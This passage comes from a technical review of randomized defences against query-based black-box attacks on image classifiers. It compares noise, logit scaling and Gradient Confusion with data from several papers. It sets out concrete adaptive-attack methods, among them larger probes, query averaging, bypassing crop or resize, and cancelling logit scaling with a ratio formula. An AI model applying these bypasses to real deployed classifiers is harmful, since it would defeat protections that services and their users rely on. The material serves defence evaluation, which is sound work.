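| ZO-signSGD, WideResNet-16 (CIFAR-10) | 3 | 2.9 | 9 | 7.1 | 53 |
| NES, Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | 1.5 | 1.6 | 3 | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| ZO-signSGD, Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | 3 | 1.1 | 9 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

On CIFAR-10, every measured slowdown is within a factor of two of the prediction, which is good agreement for a theory that treats a neural network as linear. Noise also slows the one-sided attack more than the symmetric one, as predicted.

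The results for ZO-signSGD on ImageNet don't fit the theory. Without any defence, the attack failed on 31% of the images at this probe size and on 11% at μ = 0.001, so the probe was already too large. Many attacks would have failed with or without noise, which makes the effect of noise hard to see.

The step size is one reason to expect smaller measured slowdowns than the formula predicts. NES moves each colour value by 0.01 per step, so it needs five steps to reach the edge of the budget, and the median attack on an undefended model took six. A more accurate gradient could hardly have made the attack faster, so noise can make the gradient somewhat less accurate without increasing the number of queries.

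The best-known figures from the main paper are harder to compare with the formula. With ν = 0.02 on an ImageNet ResNet-50, Qin and colleagues report that the mean for successful NES attacks rose from 1,032 to 3,042 queries and the failure rate from 0 to 24.5%. The mean roughly tripled, but counting each failure as 10,000 queries makes the slowdown at least 4.6-fold. The test also doesn't correspond to one value of α, because they tuned the probe size in the attacker's favour and let the attacker average up to ten repeats.

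The same series of tests shows that fine-tuning a classifier on noisy images can account for much of the protection that seems to come from adding noise. On CIFAR-10, NES failed on 1% of images without a defence, 5% with noise of 0.02, and 52% with noise of 0.05 and a classifier fine-tuned on noisy images. But it also failed on 41% with the fine-tuned classifier and no noise. On ImageNet, NES failed on 3% of images with fine-tuning alone, compared with 42% with both fine-tuning and noise.

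### When the noise is much larger than the probe

At smaller probe sizes, the formula predicts slowdowns by factors of hundreds or thousands. In the sweep by Qin and colleagues, NES's failure rates rise with each increase in α, but far more gradually than those predictions.

| Probe size μ | Noise ν | α | Predicted slowdown | Failures, VGG-16 (CIFAR-10) | Failures, Inception-v3 (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
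| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.5 | 0% | 18% |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 2 | 3 | 6% | 31% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 10 | 51 | 44% | 71% |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 20 | 201 | 48% | 76% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 5,001 | 62% | 87% |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 200 | 20,001 | 69% | 89% |

An undefended attack on VGG-16 takes about 280 queries, so the largest slowdown that can be measured with a limit of 10,000 queries is about 36-fold. The predicted slowdown is larger than that for α = 10 and above, so by the formula alone nearly every attack should fail.

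Many attacks still succeed when the linear model predicts a poor gradient estimate. At α = 200, the noisy attack fooled VGG-16 on 31% of the images, although the model predicts a cosine below 0.01 between the true gradient and an estimate that pools all 10,000 queries. By comparison, a single step of the undefended attack, with 15 pairs, has a cosine of 0.07.

Gradient estimation probably contributed little to these successes. An attack that steps at random moves across the whole permitted range and ends up changing each colour value by about 0.03. Combined with the defender's noise of 0.02, this is roughly Gaussian noise of 0.037, close to the 0.041 that lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's clean accuracy by 18 points. An attacker who sends thousands of such images and stops at the first wrong label can succeed on many more than 18% of images.

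In the sweep, the failure rate also depends heavily on the probe size μ that the attacker chooses. With ν = 0.02, raising μ from 0.0001 to 0.01 cuts the failure rate on VGG-16 from 69% to 6%. But too large a probe can make attacks fail more often. On undefended ImageNet images, Qin and colleagues found that raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased NES failures from 5.1% to 22.8% and Bandits failures from 5.0% to 25.7%.

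### The most efficient attacks aren't always the sturdiest

Without a defence, Bandits needed 111 queries on average on VGG-16 in the tests by Qin and colleagues, against 267 for NES. With defensive noise of 0.01 and a probe size of 0.01, NES still succeeded on every image, while Bandits failed on 58%. NES combines 15 pairs before each step, which averages out some of the noise, but Bandits updates its estimate after every pair and carries any error into the next round.

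On ImageNet, noise of 0.02 lowered the mean query count of the Bandits attack from 903 to 306, while the failure rate rose from 5% to 60%. The mean fell because it includes only successful attacks.

As the theory predicts, noise hinders Square less when its squares are larger. With ν = 0.02, Square failed on 21.5% of VGG-16 images when its size setting was 0.1, and on 10.5% when the setting was 0.5. However, the larger squares slowed the attack on the undefended model, raising the mean from 65 to 151 queries.

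The size of the permitted perturbation matters for the same reason. Under the much tighter ℓ2 budget of 1, noise of 0.02 made Square with the smaller squares fail on 64% of images, and SimBA failed on 65%. SimBA takes steps of 0.2 along one direction at a time, so in the linear model a typical step changes the loss by 0.2/√3,072, or about 0.004. The noise in the comparison is about 0.028, so the attacker would get the sign of the change wrong 46% of the time.

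By contrast, noise barely affects an attack that makes large changes to a few pixels. Dashtbani and colleagues tested BruSLe, a search that replaces pixels, with ten pixels of a CIFAR-10 image. Noise of 0.02 lowered its success rate only from 99.1% to 96.9%. In similar tests with a limit of 1,000 queries, Javeri and colleagues measured success rates of 79.8% without a defence and 82.9% with noise of 0.01.

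### Retesting input noise in 2026

In July 2026, Dashtbani and colleagues retested input noise on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, again with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and 10,000 queries. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, noise of 0.02 lowered the success rate of NES from 99.3% to 83.8% and raised the mean number of queries per successful attack from 1,406 to 2,998. The earlier paper reported a similar mean, 3,042, but more failures.

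The paper lists the step size and the number of samples for NES, but not the probe size, so α is unknown. The formula can still be tested, because at a fixed probe size the extra queries should grow with the square of the noise, so doubling ν should quadruple them. Each failure again counts as 10,000 queries in the table.

| NES against | Slowdown, ν = 0.01 | Slowdown, ν = 0.02 | Growth in extra queries (predicted: 4) |
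|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 1.6 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | 2.2 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| VGG-16 (CIFAR-10) | 1.6 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| WideResNet-28-10 (CIFAR-10) | 1.4 | 7.3 | 16 |

Three of the four classifiers come close to the prediction. The result for the fourth depends on a jump in the failure rate from 0% to 22% when the noise doubled. The tuned attack in the earlier paper failed on 5% of images with the same architecture and noise level, so an attacker with better settings might not see that jump.

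Bandits contradicts the simple picture that more noise makes an attack less successful. On all three CIFAR-10 classifiers, it succeeded more often with noise of 0.02 than with 0.01. On ResNet-18, for example, its success rate rose from 46.6% to 54.9%. More noise makes gradient estimates worse, but it also makes the classifier mislabel more images by chance. The second effect can be larger for an attack that already relies mostly on chance.

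A larger perturbation budget can cancel most of the protection. When Dashtbani and colleagues doubled the ℓ∞ budget to 0.1, the Square attack's success rate against noise of 0.02 rose from 75.5% to 97.3% on ImageNet, and from 79.0% to 97.6% on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18.

Results for the same setting can vary widely between papers. For Square against a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with noise of 0.01 and 1,000 queries, Dashtbani and colleagues report a success rate of 57% in one experiment, while Javeri and colleagues report 81%. The two groups trained or chose their classifiers separately and may have set up the attack differently. A difference of ten percentage points between two defences tested in different papers is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

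### Defences that spoil the scores but keep the label

Two defences from 2026 alter only the scores, not the image. They are useful for comparison because they never change the predicted label. Accuracy therefore stays the same, and every image that fools the undefended classifier still fools the defended one, so any drop in the attack's success rate comes from hindering the search.

Random Logit Scaling, from Dashtbani and colleagues, multiplies the logits by a positive factor m, drawn anew for each query. This raises the ratio between any two class probabilities to the power m, which preserves their order. The earlier cat image had scores of 0.70 for cat, 0.20 for dog and 0.10 for fox. If m is 0.5, the scores become about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, and the margin drops from 0.50 to 0.24. If m is 10, the score for cat is above 0.999 and the margin is almost 1.

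The table compares success rates on ImageNet with those for input noise. For logit scaling, the defender draws m uniformly from the range shown.

| Defence | Accuracy lost | NES | Bandits | Square | SignHunter | ZO-signSGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.3% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% | 79.2% |
| Noise, ν = 0.01 | 0.9 points | 97.0% | 53.2% | 85.9% | 64.5% | 77.0% |
| Noise, ν = 0.02 | 2.1 points | 83.8% | 53.3% | 75.5% | 52.2% | 67.6% |
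| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 57.8% | 54.2% | 59.6% | 24.5% | 51.8% |
| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 | 56.9% | 27.5% | 48.5% | 21.4% | 48.5% |

Logit scaling with the wider range hinders all five attacks more than input noise does, and it doesn't reduce accuracy. Based on these results, a defender who only wants to hinder score-based attackers who don't average has little reason to add noise to the image.

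Square does poorly because it keeps the lowest loss it has measured. Suppose it has recorded a margin of 0.24 for the cat image, on a draw of m = 0.5, and then tries a change that lowers the true margin from 0.50 to 0.45 by moving probability from cat to dog. With m between 0.5 and 10, the new image gives a reading below 0.24 on fewer than 1 draw in 100, so Square will almost certainly reject it.

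With the wider range, most readings are so close to 1 that they carry almost no information. Square's successful attacks on ImageNet then averaged only 14 queries, probably because the opening stripes or one of the first few squares fooled the model outright, which doesn't require useful scores.

Dashtbani and colleagues also raised the query limit from 1,000 to 10,000, and the success rate against the wider scaling range rose only from 44.5% to 46.2%. Square fools the undefended classifier on every image, and logit scaling changes no labels, so an adversarial example exists for every image. The plateau therefore shows that this version of the search has stalled, although Dashtbani and colleagues take it as a sign of robustness rather than delay. Success against input noise of 0.02 levelled off less, rising from 65.4% to 73.6% over the same increase in queries. A defence that only multiplied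 every attack's query count by a constant wouldn't produce that pattern.

### Does Gradient Confusion point attackers the wrong way?

The other score-altering defence is the Gradient Confusion Defense of Javeri and colleagues, from October 2026. On ImageNet it alters only 20 of the 1,000 scores, then rescales them to add up to 1, and adds about 15% to the running time. The success rates below are for attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 limited to 1,000 queries.

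| Defence | Bandits, ℓ∞ | Square, ℓ∞ | Square, ℓ2 | SignHunter | BruSLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 99.4% | 87.8% | 99.0% | 79.8% |
| Noise, ν = 0.01 | 41.5% | 80.5% | 24.9% | 66.5% | 82.9% |
| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 25.1% | 47.3% | 12.8% | 21.1% | 51.8% |
| Gradient Confusion | 28.1% | 30.7% | 4.2% | 14.5% | 38.6% |

This defence doesn't do best in every test. On ViT-B/16, a transformer ImageNet classifier, the Square attack succeeded against it 33.8% of the time, but only 26.7% of the time against AAA, an older defence that bends the reported loss into a wave.

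The defence is meant to turn the reported gradient away from the true one. Javeri and colleagues measured the angle between the two during Square attacks on ten CIFAR-10 images and found averages of only about 25 to 28 degrees. A step against a gradient that is 27 degrees off still lowers a linear loss by 89% as much as an equally long step against the true gradient. On ten ImageNet images, the average angles ranged from 24.5 to 84.4 degrees. Larger angles would slow an attack more, but steps against the reported gradient would still move in a direction that lowers the loss.

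An angle of 27 degrees gives the attacker the wrong sign in about 15% of comparisons in the linear model. Noise of 0.01 gives the wrong sign in 14% for a 10 × 10 square. Yet the Square attack succeeded on 80.5% of images against noise and 30.7% against Gradient Confusion, so the average angle can't explain most of the difference.

Square's successful attacks on Gradient Confusion took 11 queries on average, so it usually succeeded almost immediately or not at all. This is consistent with the search getting stuck in false minima of the reported loss. Fresh noise on each query doesn't create fixed minima, because the same image can get a different score next time. Javeri and colleagues note that the angles don't establish what causes the protection.

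### What the user of the scores pays

Even when these defences keep the label, they change the scores, which some users rely on. Dashtbani and colleagues measured the ℓ2 distance between the original and returned probabilities on CIFAR-10. Logit scaling between 0.5 and 10 distorted the scores least, with an average distance of 0.022, compared with 0.033 for input noise of 0.01 and 0.087 for noise of 0.02.

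On ImageNet, Javeri and colleagues found the opposite order. The sum of absolute changes averaged 0.11 for noise of 0.01, 0.33 for logit scaling and 0.58 for Gradient Confusion. A CIFAR-10 classifier usually gives one class nearly all the probability, so scaling changes its scores little. ImageNet scores are more spread out, so the same scaling changes them more. The average for Gradient Confusion exceeds the limit of 0.5 that the defence sets during its optimisation, perhaps because it rescales the scores afterwards.

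Unlike logit scaling and Gradient Confusion, input noise also hinders attackers who ignore the scores and use only the label. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Guo and colleagues, the label-only Boundary attack failed on 63% of correctly labelled images after 2,500 queries to the undefended classifier, and on 99% with noise of 0.041.

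## What can an attacker do who knows the transformation is there?

An attacker who knows that a service adds random noise can use larger probes or average repeated queries. An attacker who knows about a fixed transformation can limit the search to changes that survive it. A fair test of a defence has to include such adaptive attacks, because the defender can't assume the attacker won't notice the defence.

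Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, tested input noise against eight attacks and concluded that even a small amount neutralises most query-based attacks. Qin and colleagues object that this overestimates how well small noise defends, because the attacker can respond with a larger probe.

### Using a larger probe

The attacker chooses the probe size μ, so they can lower the noise ratio α = ν/μ by increasing μ, without using extra queries. In Qin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests on VGG-16 with noise of 0.01, a probe of the same size reduced NES failures to almost none. Attacks took 399 queries on average, compared with 267 on the undefended classifier.

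Probes can also be too large. As the previous section noted, raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 made NES fail more often on ImageNet even without a defence. A Gaussian probe with μ = 0.05 changes each colour value by about 0.04 on average, most of the permitted 0.05, so the attacker measures the slope of a heavily smoothed loss.

A simple model shows how the attacker should balance these errors. Suppose the loss has slope 1 and its curvatures over all directions add up to K. In a one-sided measurement, the noise adds an error with variance 2ν²/μ², and curvature adds roughly μK/2. The total squared error,

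2ν²/μ² + μ²K²/4,

is smallest when μ is about 1.7√(ν/K). At that probe size, the attacker needs about 1 + 1.4νK times as many directions as an attack with exact scores and no curvature. With ν = 0.02 and K = 50, the best probe size is 0.034 and the factor is 2.4. With K = 3,072, they are 0.004 and 88. Both factors are far below the 801 that the linear model gives for μ = 0.001. The factor also grows in proportion to ν instead of ν², so extra noise buys the defender less against an attacker who adjusts the probe.

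Larger squares also help the Square attack against noise. With noise of 0.02, raising the attack's size setting from 0.3 to 0.5 reduced failures on ImageNet's Inception-v3 from 20.7% to 15.4%. Without a defence, the larger squares increase the average number of queries. Qin and colleagues write that the average doubles, which matches their result for WideResNet-16 (122 to 250), but it rises by only 49% on VGG-16 and 27% on Inception-v3.

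### Averaging repeated queries

In a black-box attack, expectation over transformation (EOT) means sending the same image several times and averaging the scores. With M repeats, the one-sided estimate along a direction u becomes

ĝ = (1/M) Σⱼ [f(x + μu + νvⱼ) − f(x + νwⱼ)] / μ · u,

where the defender draws every vⱼ and wⱼ independently.

For a linear loss with slope 1, repeats reduce the variance of the noise in the measured slope from 2α² to 2α²/M. But N pairs of queries now cover only N/M directions. The squared error of the averaged gradient is therefore about

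d(1 + 2α²/M) ÷ (N/M) = (M + 2α²)d/N.

This is smallest at M = 1, whatever the noise. A new direction averages out the defender's noise as well as a repeat does, and also provides information about another part of the gradient. The table shows how many queries the attacker needs for the same accuracy, relative to an attack without repeats.

| Repeats M | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
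| 5 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.005 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.01 |

When the noise is much larger than the probe, repeats are almost as good as new directions. Otherwise they waste queries.

Qin and colleagues tested averaging with ν = 0.02 and a limit of 10,000 queries, counting repeats. For NES on both datasets, μ was 0.001, so α was 20. The table gives failure rates under an ℓ∞ budget, except for SimBA, which uses an ℓ2 budget. ECO, another search-based attack, changes the image in blocks.

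| Attack | CIFAR-10, M = 1 | CIFAR-10, M = 10 | ImageNet, M = 1 | ImageNet, M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 48.4% | 44.3% | 76.2% | 78.1% |
| ZO-signSGD | 49.3% | 42.1% | 82.5% | 86.1% |
| Bandits | 69.6% | 54.3% | 60.4% | 49.0% |
| Square | 30.1% | 12.1% | 35.3% | 17.1% |
| SignHunter | 36.7% | 19.1% | 53.2% | 43.1% |
| SimBA | 65.0% | 39.6% | 89.1% | 86.9% |
| ECO | 72.0% | 79.3% | 66.6% | 69.2% |

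Averaging hardly changes the NES results, as the linear model predicts for α = 20. The small differences probably come from the number of steps. NES appears to use 30 queries per step on CIFAR-10 and 60 on ImageNet, so repeating each query ten times leaves 33 steps on CIFAR-10 and 16 on ImageNet. The attack needs at least five steps on CIFAR-10 and ten on ImageNet to reach the edge of the perturbation budget, so it has few steps to spare on ImageNet. Qin and colleagues also suggest that losing steps outweighs the benefit of averaging on ImageNet.

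On CIFAR-10, the attacker can take fewer steps and benefits from making each one more accurate. Improving accuracy doesn't require repeating queries, though. With 300 queries per step, the linear model gives a cosine of 0.0152 for 15 pairs repeated ten times and 0.0156 for 150 different pairs. A fair test of averaging would compare these two attacks, since both use the same number of queries per step.

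### Why random search gains more

Square's failure rate fell by more than half on both datasets, probably because averaging makes the comparisons more reliable. In the earlier example of a 10 × 10 square, averaging ten repeats reduces wrong decisions from 23% to 9%.

That isn't enough to explain the improvement, because the attacker makes only a tenth as many comparisons. Suppose a proposed change typically moves the loss by s, and noise of size τ affects the difference between two single readings. If the attacker measures both images afresh and accepts any apparent improvement, the average fall in the loss per comparison is proportional to

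s² / √(s² + τ²/M).

Each comparison takes M times as many queries, so when the loss is linear, it falls most per query at M = 1. The attacker can then make more comparisons, which outweighs the lower reliability of each one.

Square, however, compares each new reading with the lowest one so far instead of measuring the current image again. In the earlier example, that lowest reading was about 0.05 below the true loss, while a useful 10 × 10 square changes the loss by only about 0.03. Ten repeats reduce the error to about 0.016, so the attack can recognise typical improvements again. Remeasuring the current image occasionally might give the attacker much of this benefit with fewer queries.

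The size of the gain from averaging is uncertain. Without averaging, Qin and colleagues measured a failure rate of 30.1% in one test and 21.5% in another, both at the stated square size on CIFAR-10. Under an ℓ2 budget, averaging raised Square's failure rate from 70.8% to 81.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 82.2% to 84.5% on ImageNet. Someone evaluating a defence therefore has to tune the number of repeats for each attack and budget.

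### The 2026 averaging tests

Dashtbani and colleagues ran Square with averaging against a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. With noise of 0.01, the success rate rose from 56.8% without repeats to 77.4% with five and 82.7% with ten. But they limited the attack to 1,000 iterations, so the query limit also rose from 1,000 to 5,000 and then 10,000.

Extra queries could explain all of this improvement. In two other tests in the same paper, Square without averaging succeeded on 86.4% and 89.8% of images with 10,000 queries, both higher rates than it achieved with ten repeats.

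A further test gives better evidence for averaging. With noise of 0.01, Square succeeded on 97.0% of images when it averaged 25 repeats of each query, 92.8% with 50 and 83.7% with 100. The paper limits all its evaluations to 10,000 queries, which would allow 400, 200 and 100 iterations. If that limit applied here, 25 repeats improved on the unaveraged attack, but 100 left too few iterations to change the image. With noise of 0.02, Square succeeded on 94.9% of images with 25 repeats, compared with 74% to 79% without averaging.

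Averaging also weakened random logit scaling, which multiplies the logits by a new random factor for each query. With factors between 0.5 and 1,000, Square succeeded on 43% to 46% of images without averaging and on 75.7% when it averaged 25 repeats of each query.

Averaging isn't even the best way to attack this defence. Scaling the logits leaves the ratios of their differences unchanged, so an attacker who sees three or more scores can cancel m exactly. In the earlier example, the classifier gives cat 0.70, dog 0.20 and fox 0.10. The attacker can compute

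ln(cat/dog) / ln(cat/fox) = 1.25 / 1.95 = 0.64.

If m is 0.5, the reported scores become about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, but the ratio is still 0.64. The ratio reaches zero when the score for dog equals the score for cat, so the attacker can minimise it like an ordinary loss, without any noise from the defence. Rounding could hide the smaller probabilities when m is large, but the attacker sees the scaled logits in the threat model of Dashtbani and colleagues. Their averaging attack therefore doesn't establish how much protection remains against someone who exploits the formula.

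### Is there a limit to what averaging can achieve?

Qin and colleagues argue that averaging has a limited effect, partly on the basis of their Theorem 2. It assumes that the gradient of f has a Lipschitz constant L₁. At each step, the bound on the error contains the square of the step size multiplied by

L₀²L₁d²(½ + 2ν²/(μ²M)) + ν²L₀L₁²d^2.5/μ + ν⁴L₁³d³(M + 1)/(2μ²M).

As M grows, the 2ν²/(μ²M) term disappears, but the last term shrinks only to ν⁴L₁³d³/(2μ²). On CIFAR-10 with L₀ = L₁ = 1, ν = 0.02 and μ = 0.001, the expression falls from 12.4 billion at M = 1 to 2.5 billion with unlimited repeats. The theorem therefore seems to imply that averaging can't reduce this error by more than a factor of five.

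The remaining error comes from the proof. With unlimited repeats, the average score for an image is exactly the smoothed loss f_ν, so the attack becomes a noise-free attack on f_ν, whose Lipschitz constants are no larger than those of f. The usual argument then gives only ½L₀²L₁d², or 4.7 million, over 500 times smaller than the theorem's limit.

Curvature probably explains the extra terms. Noise shifts the average loss by up to about ½L₁ν²d, but the shift is nearly the same at x and x + μu, so it mostly cancels when the attacker subtracts the two scores. A proof that bounds the two shifts separately doesn't account for this cancellation. Dividing the bound on one shift by μ and squaring the result gives the ν⁴/μ² in the last term.

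Fu and colleagues make a more basic objection to the analysis: Qin and colleagues proved upper bounds where a defence needs lower ones.

Even unlimited averaging doesn't undo the defence completely, because it leaves the attacker with f_ν instead of f, and the smoothed loss may have fewer adversarial examples. The queries also cost money. When Qin and colleagues raised the query limit in proportion to M, the failure rate of NES on CIFAR-10 fell from 48.4% without repeats to 34.2% with ten. With 20 repeats, it was 32.7%, although the attacker could use 200,000 queries per image.

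Using a larger probe was much more effective than averaging over repeats. In the linear model, M repeats reduce α by a factor of √M, so 20 repeats lower it from 20 to about 4.5. Making the probe ten times as large lowers α to 2, which would otherwise take 100 repeats. In the tests, the tenfold larger probe reduced the failure rate to 6% with the original limit of 10,000 queries. An evaluation that adds repeats but keeps a poorly chosen probe size can therefore make averaging look less effective, and the defence stronger, than they are.

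The two methods also work together. On ImageNet, NES with the larger probe failed on 31.3% of images without repeats and on 22.4% with 15 repeats and a limit of 150,000 queries.

### Matching the attack to the defence

An attack designed for one defence may be useless against another. Fu and colleagues tried three changes to the Square attack on ImageNet. One reversed the search when it stalled, raising the loss for a while before trying to lower it again. The other two sometimes accepted a worse image, one with a fixed probability and the other with a probability that fell over time, as in simulated annealing.

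Reversing worked well against AAA, which turns the reported loss into a repeating pattern. On a WideResNet-50 with the linear version of AAA, accuracy was 73.4% under the standard attack and 22.2% when the attacker reversed. Dashtbani and colleagues used a similar tactic against the wave-shaped version on CIFAR-10. The attack's success rate rose from 45.8% to 81.4%, but the average number of queries per successful attack also rose, from 115 to about 2,950.

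All three changes made Square less effective against input noise of 0.01. Accuracy was 46.4% under the standard attack and 52.8% to 56.7% under the changed versions. None of these tactics averages repeated scores, so the results don't show how RND performs against an attacker who adapts to noise. Fu and colleagues report that their Dashed Line Defense beats RND even in the worst case, but that worst case covers only these tactics.

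### When the attacker knows a fixed transformation

A fixed transformation adds no noise for the attacker to average out, but it prevents many changes to the image from affecting the model's output. Sitawarin and colleagues found that these wasted changes could make label-only attacks up to seven times less effective. They recovered most of the lost effectiveness by first identifying the preprocessing step and then accounting for it in the attack.

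Identifying a common preprocessor often took only a few hundred queries, and the attacker can reuse the result for every later image. Even the least efficient attack that used knowledge of the preprocessor beat every attack that didn't.

For cropping and resizing, Sitawarin and colleagues bypass the preprocessor:

1. The attacker applies the known crop or resize to the original image.
2. An ordinary attack searches for an adversarial version at the size the classifier uses.
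3. The attacker finds the full-size image closest to the original that the preprocessor turns into this adversarial version.

If a service crops a 256-pixel image to 224 pixels, an attacker who knows this can limit the changes to the part that remains. Ordinary attacks on this system found perturbations about 8% to 16% larger than without cropping, close to the 14% expected if they spread changes evenly over the whole image. Changing only the remaining part reduced the average perturbation size for an untargeted HopSkipJump attack from 4.2 to 3.6, the same as without cropping.

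For resizing, the last step has an exact solution. Suppose the service averages each 2 × 2 block, and the attacker wants to raise one average by 0.02. The smallest change under ℓ2 raises all four values by 0.02 and has an ℓ2 norm of 0.04. Its ℓ∞ norm is only 0.02, so under ℓ∞ the full-size perturbation is no larger than the perturbation to the resized image.

The bypass also works with score-based attacks. In the earlier linear example, averaging 2 × 2 blocks raised the number of directions from 1,024 to 3,073 for an attacker who probed every pixel. An attacker who keeps each probe constant within a block searches only 768 dimensions and needs about 769 directions. The same tiled attack would need as many on the undefended classifier, so in this example the defence doesn't slow the informed attacker.

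Rounding is harder to bypass because its output can't vary smoothly. Sitawarin and colleagues round each probe before sending it and use the change after rounding as the direction. They then use the derivative of a smooth version of the preprocessor to convert the estimate back to the original image. In the 3-bit example with a probe of 0.001, using the change after rounding would raise a single probe's typical cosine from about 0.002 to 0.018, the same as without rounding. But pixel values far from a rounding threshold still give no information until the attacker moves them closer.

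*Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* also studied label-only attackers who account for resizing. It found that most existing defences against attacks on the resizing step fail when the attacker targets the resizing and the classifier together.

### Does more randomness help?

Repeating the random draw at each step is often unnecessary in white-box attacks too. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), attacked an ImageNet classifier that rotated each image by a random angle between -90 and 90 degrees. The attack succeeded on every image both with ten steps of five draws each and with 50 steps of one draw each.

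They then reran attacks on five published random defences without averaging. One original attack had used 30,000 gradient calculations to succeed on every image, and theirs succeeded on every image with 200. Their success rates across the five defences ranged from 96.1% to 100%. Because each small step uses a fresh random draw, the randomness averages out over the course of the attack, much as the error in a gradient estimated from scores averages out when each step uses new directions.

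Gao and colleagues also argue that training a classifier to give the right answer despite a defence's randomness makes it more accurate but removes some of the protection. In their example, the input is a single number x drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1 and mean −1 or 1, depending on the class. The defence adds Gaussian noise with mean 1. The table shows this example for a noise variance of 1 and an attacker who can move x by 0.5.

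| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Correct answers that survive the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Noise, classifier unchanged | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Noise, classifier adjusted | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Majority vote over unlimited draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

The share of correct answers that survive the attack falls as the classifier learns to handle the noise, which is the trade-off they describe. But robust accuracy, which is measured over all inputs, is highest with no defence or with the majority vote. In this example, noise appears to help only because the first measure leaves out inputs that the classifier already gets wrong.

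*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) similarly warns that adding randomness rarely helps a defence that has no principled use for it. Most of this evidence concerns attackers who know the model's weights. In slides on the limits of random preprocessing, Gao concedes that these defences still make black-box attacks harder.

### What can the defender do in response?

A defender's simplest response is to limit queries. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that enough repeated queries could remove the effect of their defence's randomness, but argue that the attack would then need many more queries and be easier to detect. A service can easily recognise an exact copy of an earlier image, but blocking copies does little to prevent gradient estimation, because testing new directions works at least as well as repeating old queries.

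An attacker who does want to average can also make the copies slightly different, so the defender would have to look for similar images instead of exact copies. Changing one CIFAR-10 colour value by one level out of 255 typically changes the linear loss by about 0.00007, far less than the noise's variation of 0.02. Qin and colleagues point out that attackers can also leave long gaps between queries, forcing the service to store and search a long history.

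The service could also make the randomness repeatable by generating the noise from the image and a secret key. The same image would always get the same noise, but an outsider couldn't predict it. Repeating a query would reveal nothing new, and a borderline image would keep the same label. Fu and colleagues similarly prefer the fixed version of their defence because the random one is easier to bypass.

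Giving an image the same noise every time wouldn't stop NES, which sends different images anyway. The defender also has to decide how similar two images must be to share noise. If changing a pixel by one level produces new noise, the attacker can average over near-copies. If all images within the attacker's probe distance get the same noise, it largely cancels when the attacker subtracts one image's score from another's.

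*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) proposes secret preprocessing for files instead of images. It notes that attackers can often guess a system's preprocessing because there are few common choices. Its defence uses steps from the AES encryption standard to encrypt each 16-byte block of the input with a secret key before classification. This hides the transformation even from an attacker who knows the general method. The same input and key always give the same output.

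A secret key makes it harder to prepare an attack on a copy of the system, but doesn't by itself rule out adversarial inputs.
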